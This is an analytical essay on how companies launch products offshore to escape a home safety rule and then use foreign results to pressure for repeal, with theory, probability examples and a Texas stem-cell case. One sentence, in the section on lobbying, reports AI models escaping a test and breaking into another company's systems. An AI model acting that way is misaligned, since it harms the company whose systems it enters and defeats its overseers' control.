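# Offshore deployment followed by domestic political pressure as a route around AI safety rules

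## What the two-step route is and how to recognise it

In the two-step route, a company that cannot or does not want to meet a safety rule first launches its product where the rule does not apply, then uses the results there to argue for weakening or removing the rule at home. The home jurisdiction is the country, state or bloc whose rule is the target, and the host jurisdiction is the place with looser rules where the product launches first. "Offshore" means anywhere outside the home jurisdiction, including another state of the same federation. Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, notes that American states already serve as offshore jurisdictions for one another, such as Delaware for incorporating companies and South Dakota for setting up trusts, and sees little reason to think that state limits on artificial intelligence would fare differently.

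### An invented example

Suppose a company builds an AI system to read chest scans for early signs of lung cancer. The medical regulator in country A refuses to license the system because the company has tested it only on stored scans and has never followed patients to see whether its readings led to better care. In the first step of the route, the company registers the system in country B, which requires nothing more, and clinics there use it on 20,000 people over eighteen months.

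The second step begins when people in A take notice. Some of the 20,000 had travelled from A, and one of them tells a newspaper that the clinic in B found a tumour her own hospital had missed. The company publishes figures showing that the wait for a scan result in B has fallen from five weeks to two days. A legislator in A reads the patient's account into the record and asks why citizens must fly abroad for a scan. Within a year the legislature amends the licensing law so that clinical use in another country can replace the follow-up study, and the system goes on sale in A.

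The testimonial and the waiting times are visible results, meaning outcomes of the offshore deployment that people in the home jurisdiction see. Neither is evidence about whether patients fare better, which was the regulator's original question. If the clinics in B had recorded every cancer the system caught and every one it missed, their records could have answered that question better than a small study in A. The route can therefore produce good evidence as well as bad, and a company's use of it does not settle whether the home rule was worth keeping.

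### A five-part test

A case counts as a completed instance of the route when all of the following hold:

1. A home rule blocked or slowed the product.
2. The company deployed the product offshore.
3. Results of that deployment became visible at home.
4. Someone used those results in the argument for changing the rule.
5. The rule, or its enforcement, then changed.

Part 4 says "someone" because the pressure need not come from the company. In the example, the patient and the legislator do most of the arguing, and the company may have planned none of it. This makes the test looser than a related idea in legal scholarship. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) uses its title as the term for running a business whose plan depends in large part on getting the law changed, and concedes that how large the part must be is a matter of degree. Plans are hard to document from outside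 a company, but launches, news reports, speeches and amendments can be dated.

Part 5 covers enforcement because a company gains as much from a rule that nobody applies as from a repealed one. Barry and Pollman make this point about regulators who credibly commit not to enforce the law, and Adam Thierer's *Innovation Arbitrage, Technological Civil Disobedience & Spontaneous Deregulation* (Technology Liberation Front, 2016) describes rules that remain formally in place but lose their force in practice. Such lapses are easy to overcount, so an unenforced rule should count as a change only if the authorities had enforced it before and there is an identifiable act, such as published guidance, a dropped prosecution or a promise of leniency.

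If parts 1 to 4 hold and the rule stands, the company or its allies tried the route and failed. Any estimate of how often the route works should include these failed attempts. They are the most likely to go unreported, so an estimate based only on well-known cases will be too high because of this selection effect.

### Tactics that resemble it

Most writing about AI companies and borders concerns regulatory arbitrage, which is choosing where or how to operate so that a looser rule applies, without trying to change any rule. The scan company would be doing this if it had settled in B and lost interest in A. Nussbaum compares the AI version with offshore finance and with "flags of convenience", where shipowners register vessels in Panama or Liberia to escape costly safety requirements. Tshilidzi Marwala, in United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), expects that developers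 who find one country's safety audits too burdensome may move their work to another. Both describe companies going abroad to avoid a rule, but not the second step of pressing for the rule to be changed at home.

A company that moves an activity abroad but keeps serving customers at home is harder to classify. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, call this evasion, and distinguish it from complying with a rule and from withdrawing from the market. Their example is Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair use defence, and European readers could still use the service. This worked without a change in European law, so it was arbitrage. Lancieri and colleagues judge evasion to be relatively rare even among digital firms, partly because companies know that governments can extend their laws to conduct abroad.

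Elizabeth Pollman argues in *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) that some companies go beyond arbitrage because their products need markets that arbitrage cannot open. The scooter-rental company Bird, for example, could not have grown, or raised the money it wanted, by operating only in cities with favourable laws. After setbacks in some cities, it drew on its users' support and lobbied to return under new rules. The same reasoning suggests that the two-step route will attract companies whose home market is large and closed to them, but will hold little appeal for those that can do well enough elsewhere.

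A company that threatens to leave also uses other jurisdictions as leverage, but its argument is about what the home jurisdiction stands to lose. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the company would cease operating in Europe if it could not comply with the European Union's planned AI law. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) recounts that Thierry Breton, the responsible European commissioner, replied that the rules "cannot be bargained", and that two days after the threat Altman said OpenAI had no plans to leave. No product had moved, and there were no results to cite. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), OpenAI has also warned that regulatory arbitrage will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight, which is another forecast about exit. A threat that a company carries out can become the first step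 of the route if the product then does well abroad and people at home hear of it.

The tactic readers may know best is breaking the rule at home, as Uber did. The company opened in cities whose taxi regulations made its business legally doubtful, and built up a customer base before officials could respond. When New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed a limit on its growth in 2015, Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed users a twenty-five-minute wait for a car and directed them to a petition. Barry and Pollman report that city hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days; the city dropped the plan. The pressure came from New Yorkers who used the service in New York. A regulator can at least inspect a company that breaks the rule at home, fine it and demand its data. In an offshore launch, the home regulator has none of these powers over the host country's clinics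 or roads, and much of what it learns comes from the company itself. The two tactics can overlap, since a company may defy the rules in one city and cite the outcome in the next.

Lobbying is part of the two-step route only when lobbyists use what happened after an offshore launch to argue for loosening a rule. Ordinary lobbying doesn't require a deployment anywhere. Barry and Pollman describe most of it as defensive, as when American carmakers fought stricter fuel-efficiency standards to protect a business that was already legal and profitable. Some lobbying even seeks stricter rules. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to toughen an AI safety law it had earlier opposed, after OpenAI's own models escaped a test and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

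### Why a case can pass the test and prove little about cause

In the invented example, the law in A changed after the results from B arrived, but it may have changed for another reason. Perhaps A was short of radiologists and a new government had won office on a promise to cut waiting lists. In that case, ministers had already decided to change the law, and the patient's story only helped them justify it.

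In political science, process tracing is the close study of the sequence of events within a single case. Mahoney, writing in *Sociological Methods and Research*, says it can help establish three things: that an initial event took place, that a later outcome occurred, and that the event caused the outcome. The five parts deal with the first two and leave causation open. They are what Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, calls hoop tests, which eliminate a hypothesis if it fails but only somewhat weaken its rivals if it passes. For example, the offshore step could not have worked by this route if nobody in A had heard of the clinics in B, but knowing that people had heard of them does not settle whether it did.

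Research on lobbying has the same difficulty. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, reviewed three ways of measuring influence and found shortcomings in all of them: tracing the process, asking participants who they think was influential, and comparing the outcome with what each group wanted. The third is the most likely to mislead here, because a group can get what it wants without having done anything to cause it. *Structural lobbying power* (2026) uses a survey of interest-group leaders in eight European polities to study how far organisations attain their goals when they lobby little or not at all.

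Two kinds of evidence would be stronger. One is a comparison case. This would be a country C with the same shortage of radiologists and the same recorded refusal, but where the results from B attracted no attention. If C loosened its law in the same year as A, the offshore step would start to look as if it had no effect. If C kept its law, the step would look more important. Because a researcher could easily pick a single comparison country to suit the conclusion, the synthetic control method (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2011) is more disciplined. The researcher builds a weighted blend of several countries that closely matches A in the years before the event, then measures how far A departs from the blend afterwards. The method suits outcomes that vary from year to year, such as the number of licences granted, better than a law that changes once.

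Timing and comparisons between regions can also support a weaker inference. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) examines whether sales of new crypto tokens moved to Europe after American regulators signalled tougher enforcement in July 2017. No regulatory shock affected all of Europe at that time, so the American signal is a more plausible cause of any shift, though the paper acknowledges other possible explanations. Even a firm result would cover only the move offshore, not whether any law changed because of it.

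The other kind of evidence is a dated record of legislators' reasons. Suppose committee minutes show that a member opposed the amendment in March, heard the patient in May, and voted for it in June, citing the clinics in B. Collier would call this a smoking gun. Finding it strongly supports the hypothesis, but its absence does not refute it, since legislators do not write down everything that influences them. Stated reasons can also be pretexts, so the dates matter as much as the words. A draft of the amendment from before the launch in B would show that at least the idea came from somewhere else. The offshore results might still have hastened the vote or won over the last few members, but a careful account would claim no more than that. Collier notes that a single decisive test is rare in social science, but that several weaker tests can sometimes be decisive together.

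### The AI safety rules at stake

Four kinds of rule matter here. Approval before sale, as in the example, keeps a product off the market until a regulator agrees. Duties on developers of frontier models apply to companies building general-purpose AI at or near the most capable level of its time. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) sorts possible duties into keeping risks to society tolerable, securing models against theft, and giving information to regulators and users. A requirement to test before release obliges the developer to look for dangerous behaviour first, whether or not a regulator can then block the release. A ban forbids a type of system or a use of it. Some proposals fall between these kinds. In October 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic told California's governor that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic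 tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky models*).

The route is better suited to getting around bans and refused approvals than duties to publish safety information. Bans and refused approvals keep the product out of the home jurisdiction, so there is little or no domestic experience to compare with reports from abroad. A duty to publish safety information seldom stops a launch, and complying may be cheaper for a company than launching elsewhere.

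How much a good offshore record shows depends on the kind of harm the rule is meant to prevent. Suppose the scanning system causes a serious injury once in every 100,000 uses. There would be about an 82 per cent chance of no such injuries in 20,000 uses in B. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a clean record over 20,000 independent uses rules out only injury rates above roughly 1 in 6,700. If A then ran ten million scans a year, the same record and testimonials would be compatible with anything from no injuries to about 1,500 a year.

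Delay has a similar effect. Patients see within days that their results came quickly, but a slow-growing tumour that the system missed may not show itself until after the legislature in A has voted. Harm can also surface where nobody connects it with the product. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) describes companies that respond to regulation by shifting functions across borders or passing risk to the businesses that use their systems, so a rule appears to succeed while the harm returns elsewhere in another form. If the harm is reversible, a legislature that has been too trusting can restore the rule and repair most of the damage, but it cannot undo a death or recall a dangerous AI model once people have downloaded its weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone with enough computing power run it.

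Refusing a licence also has hidden victims. Newspapers do not report on the people in A whose cancers went unfound because the system was unavailable, and pressure from abroad may be the only thing that brings their losses into the debate. A register in B that followed all 20,000 patients for five years, together with a matched group in A who had no access to the system, would show many of the losses on both sides, though not the rarest.

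## Why results from abroad could undo a rule at home: theories and models

Several theories are relevant to why results from country B might lead country A's government to change its law. Most concern companies that get around a rule at home, so they need some adjustment to fit the two-step route.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond to a firm, organisation or state that performs badly. They can leave (exit), or they can complain and press for change (voice). Thierer's *Voice, Exit, and Innovation* quotes Hirschman's view that voice is more effective when "backed up by the threat of exit", whether the threat is open or implied. Hirschman thought this was true of governments as well as firms.

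In the two-step route, exit also lets people argue from experience. Before the clinics in B opened, patients in A could complain only that the regulator had refused them a product. Once the clinics opened, patients from A who were treated there could also describe what the product did for them.

But Hirschman worried that exit could weaken voice. If the most dissatisfied parents move their children to other schools, the schools they leave face less pressure to improve. Medical travel could have the same effect. The patients who can afford to fly to B are often the ones with the time and connections to lobby in A, and they have less reason to do so once they have had the treatment. A government might even welcome the clinics in B, because they let it keep its rule without facing its most determined critics.

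Ilya Somin, a law professor replying to Thierer, argues that exit weakens voice only in narrow circumstances. The people who leave must be able to win a reform that the others could not win without them, they must prefer to leave anyway, and they must have a way out that the others lack. Somin doubts that people who could get what they want at home would often leave. He also cites studies finding that school vouchers improved the public schools that some families left. A patient with a growing tumour would probably leave even if reform were possible, because a flight takes a day and an amendment may take years. Whether travel raises or lowers the pressure in A therefore depends on what the travellers do when they return, and a company that still wants to sell in A has good reason to encourage them to talk.

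### Evasion as a demonstration

Hirschman's theory explains why people might press harder for change, but a government also has to believe that the change would be safe. Elert and Henrekson (2016), in *Evasive entrepreneurship*, offer an account of how it might come to believe this. They define evasive entrepreneurship as profit-driven business activity that uses innovations to get around existing institutions, mainly laws and regulations, by exploiting contradictions in them. They make four propositions, which in simplified form are:

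1. Evasive entrepreneurs introduce new technologies or new forms of organisation in order to evade existing rules for profit.
2. Contradictions in the rules make evasion possible, and more or larger contradictions make it more likely.
3. Evasion tends to reduce welfare if the rule was improving it, and to raise welfare if the rule had some other motive or has become obsolete.
4. Evasion that succeeds financially can overcome political inertia and bring about reform.

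The relevant contradiction for an offshore launch is a difference in rules between places. One of Elert and Henrekson's examples is William Lee, who invented a knitting machine in Elizabethan England. The queen refused him a patent because she feared the machine would put her subjects out of work, so Lee moved to France and got one from Henry IV. Their account ends there, which makes Lee's story a case of arbitrage.

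A government may leave a poor rule in place because nobody knows what would happen without it. Evasion can lead to reform by showing the likely consequences on a small scale. In 1978, farmers in a poor village in the Chinese province of Anhui secretly divided up their collective land so that each household could farm its own share. The next year's grain harvest equalled the previous five combined. Local officials who favoured reform had chosen not to enforce the rules, and cited the experiment when they lobbied for change. The central government later approved a similar system and extended it nationwide.

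The harvest was better evidence than most product launches provide, because grain is easy to count, the gain appeared within a year, and the village's past harvests offered a comparison, although weather can also make one year better than another. But the farmers were breaking a rule at home. The Swedish entrepreneur Olof Stenhammar did something similar in 1984, when he opened an options exchange after noticing that the country's stock market monopoly did not cover options. A government committee was sceptical at first but, after he lobbied it, recommended abolishing the monopoly. In both cases the authorities could inspect the activity, which is much harder after an offshore launch.

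Elert and Henrekson concede that they may be looking at "winners", since successful evaders are the easiest to find. Their cases do include some failures. Swedish courts convicted the founders of The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, and several American cities banned ride-hailing companies.

There is also a gap between their third and fourth propositions. Whether evasion raises welfare depends on the quality of the rule, but financial success sets off reform, and a clinic can make a lot of money from a treatment that doesn't work. Elert and Henrekson expect harmful evasion to meet more opposition and to end more often in a ban. That is plausible when the people harmed know who harmed them and live where the law is made, but in an offshore launch many of them live in B and have no vote in A.

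### Which companies can apply the pressure

Barry and Pollman link a company's ability to change the law as part of its business to the nature of that business, the nature of the laws in its way, and the company's stage and status. Well-funded, well-connected start-ups that can grow quickly and appeal to customers across income groups have the advantage. They do best against state and local laws, and when they work through politics instead of the courts.

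Barry and Pollman use Tesla as an example. Many American states prohibit carmakers from selling directly to customers, and the large manufacturers had tried repeatedly over fifty years to loosen those laws. Tesla built its business around direct sales, and Barry and Pollman report that it won significant victories in several states despite being much smaller. ResponsibleOhio, a group that wanted to legalise marijuana and give its backers the exclusive right to grow it for recreational use, lost its ballot measure despite spending more than $20 million on it.

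A company that has launched only abroad lacks some of the advantages that Barry and Pollman describe. One tactic they describe is to grow "too big to ban" before regulators can act, as Uber is known for doing, but a company with no customers in A has nothing there for a government to take away. It also has no users in A to mobilise, apart from those who travelled, so it has to rely on people who want a product they have never used. That should make the route weaker than rule-breaking at home, except where people want the product very strongly, as those with an untreatable disease do.

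Barry and Pollman think companies of this kind can sometimes improve the law. Some rules give large benefits to a small group, such as the owners of taxi licences, and spread the costs thinly across the public. No single passenger loses enough to organise against such a rule, but a company with profits at stake has reason to, and its app can make complaining almost effortless for everyone else.

AI safety rules often have the reverse pattern. A rule against releasing a dangerous model gives a little protection to each of a very large number of people and places a heavy burden on a few developers. The developers are then the small, organised group, and mobilising their users adds to an advantage they already had. Barry and Pollman themselves warn that companies will generally use political power for their own interests, not society's.

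### The case for innovation arbitrage

Thierer's 2016 essay for the Technology Liberation Front calls it "innovation arbitrage" when innovators move to places with more welcoming rules. The idea is close to regulatory arbitrage, but Thierer expects the move, or even the threat of it, to influence policy at home. His main example is Comma.ai, a start-up that planned to sell a $999 kit to make ordinary cars partly self-driving. In October 2016 the American road safety regulator urged the company to delay sales until it could ensure the kit was safe. The founder, George Hotz, cancelled the product and tweeted "Hello from Shenzhen, China." Thierer thought such a threat could work because officials wanted both safer roads and a domestic car industry. About a month later Comma.ai said it would publish its code for anyone to use, which Hotz presented as a way around the regulator, so the threat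 to leave was never properly tested.

*Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance* (Thierer, 2020) develops this into a general defence of evasion. Governments add rules more readily than they remove them, and those who profit from an old rule will fight to keep it. Thierer believes that courts and legislatures have largely stopped checking regulators. Good arguments may not be enough to remove a rule either. In his account, economists spent decades criticising the rules that protected taxi companies and hotels, with little effect. The debate changed within a few years after Uber and Airbnb gave people an alternative.

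Argument alone might fail to overturn a ban, because the ban prevents the domestic experience that could show it to be a mistake. Using the scanning system in B finally tests the regulator's original judgement.

A mistaken delay can also cause deaths. The Technology Liberation Front essay includes an estimate by Thierer and a colleague, Caleb Watney, of the additional deaths if premarket approval slowed the arrival of highly automated vehicles in the United States. The estimate is 15,500 deaths over 31 years for a 5 per cent slowdown, and 112,400 over 40 years for a 25 per cent slowdown. These figures depend on the vehicles being safer than human drivers, which is what an approval process would be trying to find out. If they are safer, delaying them would cause deaths just as releasing a faulty product does, but officials would probably not be blamed for those deaths.

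Thierer also argues that evasion can make officials more accountable. He regards it as a form of dissent much milder than rebellion. People who use a forbidden service show officials which rule they object to, and the officials have to explain why the rule should stay. Tightening a rule that the public thinks absurd may only lead to more evasion. On this view, a government is under more pressure to justify its rules if its innovators can move to a neighbouring country and its citizens can buy services there.

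Thierer accepts that some technologies carry risks serious enough to need formal regulation, but the defence still has a weakness. He observes that governments find it extremely hard to take a product away once people rely on it. He counts this as a strength, but it protects harmful products from good rules as well as useful products from bad ones. If A drops a rule on weak evidence from B and the harm appears three years later, people's reliance on the product will make the rule difficult to restore.

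### The regulation game, with one more move

Lancieri and colleagues model the government's side as a three-step game. First, a government decides whether to regulate a technology. If it does, it normally starts with rules that apply only within its borders, because it can investigate and enforce most cheaply where it has its own staff and police.

Companies then choose whether to comply, withdraw from the market or evade the rule, as Google did with its book scanning. Evasion is harder for a carmaker than for a company that provides its service online, because officials can stop cars at a port.

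In the third step, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends the reach of its law. For example, after a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress extended the law in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires American companies to hand over data under a warrant wherever they keep it. The steps may repeat several times before ending in one of four outcomes: no rule, compliance, a mixture of compliance and evasion, or withdrawal.

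When Lancieri and colleagues add other countries to the game, companies can also influence the rules abroad by sharing their gains with a host government. Their example is Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation and had more reason to keep both as those companies brought in jobs and exports. Such a host also benefits when the results look good. If clinics bring B a large income from foreign patients, for example, its health ministry has little incentive to count the failures.

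The two-step route adds a fourth step. The company has withdrawn from A, or never entered, and is selling in B. People in A see the results, and A's government has to make its first decision again, with different beliefs and under different pressure. The game allows for this, since Lancieri and colleagues note that players may change position when they get better information about costs and benefits. But the information may not be better here, because the company chose B and has much influence over which results reach A.

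The extra step also changes the earlier ones. A company loses less by withdrawing if it may be able to return on better terms, so more companies should be willing to withdraw. Extending the law's reach also becomes less effective, because the government of A may be able to punish the company for what it does in B but cannot stop A's citizens from hearing about it.

### When a government keeps a rule

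A simple condition shows what is at stake when the first decision reopens. A government keeps a rule while

**H > L + C**

where H is the harm it believes the rule prevents, L is the benefit it believes people lose because of the rule, and C is the political cost of keeping it. All three are in the same units, such as millions of dollars a year. C includes lost votes and donations, bad press and the time that ministers spend defending the rule.

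Results from abroad can change all three terms. A clean safety record lowers H, and reports of recoveries or shorter waits raise L. A campaign by patients and legislators raises C, even if nobody in government has changed their mind about the product. A serious accident in B would instead strengthen the rule. Experiments can measure how much foreign success stories shift public opinion.

In an invented example, H is 100, L is 60 and C is 20. The rule stays because H is greater than L plus C, which is 80. If the results from B lower H by 10 and raise L and C by 10 each, H is 90 and L plus C is 100, so the rule goes. Any one of these changes alone would have left the rule in place.

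How far H should fall depends on how rare the feared harm is. Suppose the government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the scanning system is dangerous and a 90 per cent chance that it is harmless. It then learns that 20,000 uses in B caused no serious injuries. If a dangerous system would seriously injure one person in every 5,000, it would have had only about a 2 per cent chance of causing no serious injuries in B. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, then reduces the chance of danger from 10 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. H falls from 100 to about 2, and the government should drop the rule.

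Now suppose that a dangerous system would injure only one person in 100,000, as in the earlier calculation, but so severely that H again starts at 100. Even a dangerous system would then have had an 82 per cent chance of a clean record, so the chance of danger falls only to about 8.3 per cent and H to about 83, which is still more than 80. The evidence does not justify removing the rule, but a rise of 4 in the political cost would lead to its removal anyway. Both calculations assume that the clinics would have noticed and reported any injury, and that people in A would use the system in the same way.

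The condition treats the government as a single person who adds up the losses. But a repeal needs a majority and a place in the legislative timetable, so a rule can survive for years after the total favours repeal. The condition also describes what governments do, which can differ from what they should do. C is a loss to politicians. For the public, the rule is worth keeping if the harm it actually prevents is greater than the benefit it actually denies them.

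### How a useless treatment can look like a success

H and L are beliefs, and testimonials can make them very inaccurate. In another invented example, 2,000 people travel to B for a treatment that does nothing. Their illness varies from month to month, so by chance 300 improve, 100 get worse and 1,600 stay the same. Of those who improve, 20 per cent tell their story in public. Only 2 per cent of those who get worse do so, perhaps because they are too ill or embarrassed, or because no clinic invites them to.

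The public in A therefore hears 60 good stories and 2 bad ones, a ratio of 30 to 1, when the true ratio of improvement to decline is 3 to 1. The tenfold difference is a selection effect: people who improved are ten times as likely to speak as people who declined. Treating more people does not correct it. With 20,000 patients, the public would hear 600 good stories and 20 bad ones, which would sound more convincing but be just as misleading.

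Even the true ratio would mislead. If the clinics published every outcome, readers would see three patients improve for each one who got worse, and might reasonably conclude that the treatment worked. To see that it did not, they would need a comparison group of 2,000 similar people who had no treatment, of whom about 300 would improve and about 100 would get worse. A difference of up to about 44 between the two groups in the number who improved would be within the usual range of chance.

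The table adds a harmful treatment and an effective one, with the same rates of speaking out.

| Invented group of 2,000 people | Improve | Get worse | Good stories | Bad stories | Ratio the public hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 300 | 100 | – | – | – |
| Useless treatment | 300 | 100 | 60 | 2 | 30 to 1 |
| Harmful treatment | 300 | 200 | 60 | 4 | 15 to 1 |
| Effective treatment | 600 | 50 | 120 | 1 | 120 to 1 |

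The harmful treatment doubles the number of people who get worse, yet the public still hears fifteen good stories for every bad one. A comparison with the untreated group would immediately show that 100 more people got worse with the treatment.

The comparison works only if the two groups are alike at the start. People who can travel abroad for treatment may be richer and fitter than those who stay at home, and might have done better even without the treatment. Assigning people to the groups at random is the most reliable way to avoid this.

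### When the home rule is the mistake

Suppose instead that the treatment is the effective one, and that A refused to license it because an early trial was too small to detect the benefit. In B, 4,000 patients apply and the clinics have room for 2,000, so the health ministry chooses by lottery and then follows all 4,000. Of the 2,000 treated patients, 600 improve and 50 get worse, compared with 300 and 100 of the 2,000 untreated. Chance could hardly explain differences that large, and because a lottery decided who was treated, neither could wealth or fitness.

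If 10,000 people a year in A have the same illness, the refusal means that each year 1,500 fewer of them improve and 250 more get worse. If the regulator in A insists on a new three-year trial, the totals over that time are 4,500 and 750. The regulator may have good questions to ask first, such as whether patients in B are similar to those in A and whether side effects could appear later. It could answer the first from existing medical records in much less than three years. The second requires continued monitoring, which can go on after approval.

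The regulator may still keep the rule. Officials can expect blame for injuries caused by a treatment they approved, but very little for recoveries they prevented. C is then negative, because keeping the rule is politically safer than removing it, and a government can keep the rule even when it knows that L is greater than H. Patients who return from B and speak to newspapers raise C, and may do more to correct the mistake than the data alone would. This is the situation Thierer has in mind, and in Elert and Henrekson's terms it is evasion of a rule that no longer serves its purpose.

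The effective treatment and the useless one would look much the same to a newspaper reader in A, who would read about dozens of grateful patients and one or two unhappy ones in either case. The regulator can tell the treatments apart if it obtains the outcomes of everyone the clinics in B treated and everyone who lost the draw.

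## Case histories from medicine: stem-cell clinics and gene therapy abroad

Clinics that sell unapproved stem-cell treatments seldom keep the records a regulator would need to tell whether the treatments work. They typically publish no data on their patients' results, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Dismayed as Texas Leans into Unproved Stem Cell Treatments* (2017), so outside researchers cannot check even the successes. Texas and Montana have still loosened their laws on experimental treatment, after campaigners argued that patients were already going abroad for it. The treatments had moved abroad because a federal rule forbids the sale of a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and neither state could remove that rule.

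### Celltex moves its treatment to Mexico

Stem cells can keep multiplying and turn into other kinds of cell, so they might one day repair damaged tissue. Regulators have approved some uses against blood diseases and cancers. *Making Stem Cell Interventions and Advertisements Safer and More Effective in Texas* (Venkatesh and Matthews, 2022) classes most other uses as experimental. Celltex Therapeutics, a Houston company, takes a small piece of fat from a customer, grows millions of stem cells from it in a laboratory and returns them to the body, usually through a drip.

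In an interview for Courthouse News Service's *Stem Cell Therapy* (2018), Celltex co-founder David Eller said the idea came from Rick Perry, then governor of Texas. By Eller's account, Perry was tired of Texans having to go to Japan or Germany for stem-cell treatment and promised him a state law making it legal at home. Eller's co-founder, the surgeon Stanley Jones, injected Perry with stem cells during a back operation in July 2011. Treatment abroad had therefore given Perry a reason to loosen the rules before Celltex sent anyone to Mexico.

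The FDA does not require approval for some treatments that return a patient's own cells after only "minimal manipulation". In a letter on 24 September 2012, it told Celltex that growing the cells in a laboratory went beyond this and made them drugs. According to Scientific American's *Controversial Stem Cell Company Moves Treatment out of U.S.* (2013), the FDA also said Celltex had not fixed faults that inspectors found in its cell bank in April. Celltex, which had about 230 clients by the time of the letter, soon stopped injecting the cells. On 25 January 2013 it e-mailed its customers that it expected to offer treatment in Mexico very soon.

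Celltex moved only the infusions to Mexico. It still collected and grew the cells in Houston, then exported them under a permit to a private hospital in Cancun. Azvolinsky's *Texas Stem Cell Law Opens Door for Controversial Treatments* describes the customers there as mostly American. Mexico's medical regulator had approved the treatments. By early 2018 Celltex was charging $6,500 to extract and store the cells, $13,000 for one infusion and up to $80,000 for a package of ten.

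Celltex publicized the results in Texas. In January 2018 it invited 115 people to a Houston hotel, where it served wine and shrimp and presented testimonials. Debbie Bertrand, who has multiple sclerosis, said on video that she had gone from a wheelchair to a walker. An 80-year-old property developer with Parkinson's disease said he could tee up his own golf ball again. Multiple sclerosis often eases and worsens without treatment, so stories like Bertrand's are especially prone to the selection effect calculated earlier.

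Celltex's chief scientist told the same audience that none of the more than 4,000 people the company had treated had reported any side effects. Such reports depend on patients noticing a problem after they fly home, linking it to the infusion and telling the company that sold it. If Celltex had followed all 4,000 and found no harm, it could have ruled out a rate of harm above about 1 in 1,300 with 95 per cent confidence. In the sales contract, customers acknowledged that Celltex did not claim stem cells would have any effect on their health.

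Soon after the FDA's letter, Celltex promised to start an approved clinical trial within two months. In January 2013 it postponed the start until some time after a March meeting with the agency. Five years later Eller said that trials were good for a firm's credibility but earned it no money. He recalled that DuPont, where he had once worked, had spent more than $1.2 billion and over ten years on a trial for a single drug. He said Bertrand did not have enough years left to wait for a trial. This is a serious complaint about the money and time approval takes, but it gives no reason to think that the treatment works.

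### Who persuaded the Texas legislature

In 2017 Texas legislators considered House Bill 810, which allowed people with severe chronic or terminal illnesses to use adult stem-cell treatments that the FDA had not approved. Thirteen people testified for the bill before a House committee on 18 April, and nobody testified against it. The Texas House Public Health Committee's *Witness List* (2017) lists Rick Hardcastle, a former state representative, as representing himself and Celltex, and Jennifer Ziegler as representing Patients For Stem Cells. Both supported the bill again at the Senate hearing on 17 May, along with two other people, but the Texas Senate Health and Human Services Committee's *Witness List* (2017) lists Hardcastle as representing only himself. David Bales, the chairman of Texans for Cures, which campaigns for stem-cell research, was the only opponent at that hearing.

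Celltex therefore had a spokesman at the first hearing. Results from Mexico are harder to find in the record. *Adult Stem Cell Therapy Bill Headed to Full Texas Senate* (2017), from Senator Paul Bettencourt's office, quotes two women with multiple sclerosis, one of whom said that she "wouldn't be here today" without adult stem-cell treatments. Bettencourt, the bill's Senate sponsor, held their hands as he closed the debate and credited the cells in their bodies with helping them. His office did not say where either woman had been treated.

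The argument about travel is easier to document. In *Allowing patients to access investigational stem cell treatments* (2017), a House Research Organization summary for House members, supporters argue that many Texans had already gone abroad for such treatments and should be able to get them at home. Neither this summary nor Bettencourt's release mentions Mexico or includes outcomes for patients treated abroad.

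On 11 May Representative Drew Springer tearfully told the House that stem cells might give his wife, paralysed since a diving accident, a chance to walk. His speech did more for the bill than any other, though it did not rely on treatment results. A group of Republicans who had been obstructing business that night gave way after it, according to a newspaper report quoted in Knoepfler's *Risky pro stem cell clinic bills still alive in Texas Legislature* (2017). The next morning Springer said he wanted Texans who were going to places like Panama and China for the treatments to be able to have them in their own state.

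Sally Temple, the president of the International Society for Stem Cell Research, warned legislators that the bill and two related ones would cause more deaths than they prevented, and cited three women who had gone blind after procedures at a Florida clinic. Paul Knoepfler, a stem-cell scientist in California, also objected because he expected clinics to sell false hope. A supporter whose group had testified replied on his blog that patients had asked for a solution and elected officials had delivered one. The final version passed the House 145 to 0 and the Senate 30 to 0.

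### What the Texas law changed

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 810* (2017) was narrower than either side's rhetoric suggested. A treatment qualifies only if researchers are already testing it on people in a clinical trial. A certified physician must give it at a hospital, a surgical centre or a medical school. A review board attached to a medical school, or to a hospital with at least 150 beds, must oversee the treatment, record its effects on each patient and publish a yearly report. The House Research Organization's summary of the earlier House version mentions none of these safeguards, so the bill seems to have become stricter during passage.

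The FDA also kept its power to act against anyone who sold unapproved drugs. Opponents had questioned whether the bill would give patients anything the agency did not already allow. The law did not quickly bring Celltex's treatment back to Texas. In early 2018, the two state agencies responsible had not yet written the rules, and the company was still sending customers to Cancun. Legislators passed another bill in 2019. *Another Bill Expanding Adult Stem Cell Therapies Passed Unanimously to Governor* (Office of Senator Paul Bettencourt, 2019) describes it as a clarification of the first.

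The law's own reports can't yet show how many patients have used it. Venkatesh and Matthews found that legislators had moved the start of reporting from 2019 to 2027. Supporters defended the law as a way to give patients more choice, but it will have been in force for nearly ten years before it produces the information patients would need.

The same brief cites more than 400 patients with reported side effects from experimental stem-cell treatments between 2004 and 2020, including infections, inoperable tumours and deaths. In 2018 Dorothy O'Connell went to a small clinic near Houston for arthritis treatment and received injections from a contaminated batch. She and several other people who received the same product developed serious bacterial infections. Neither she nor her daughter had known the FDA had not approved the treatment.

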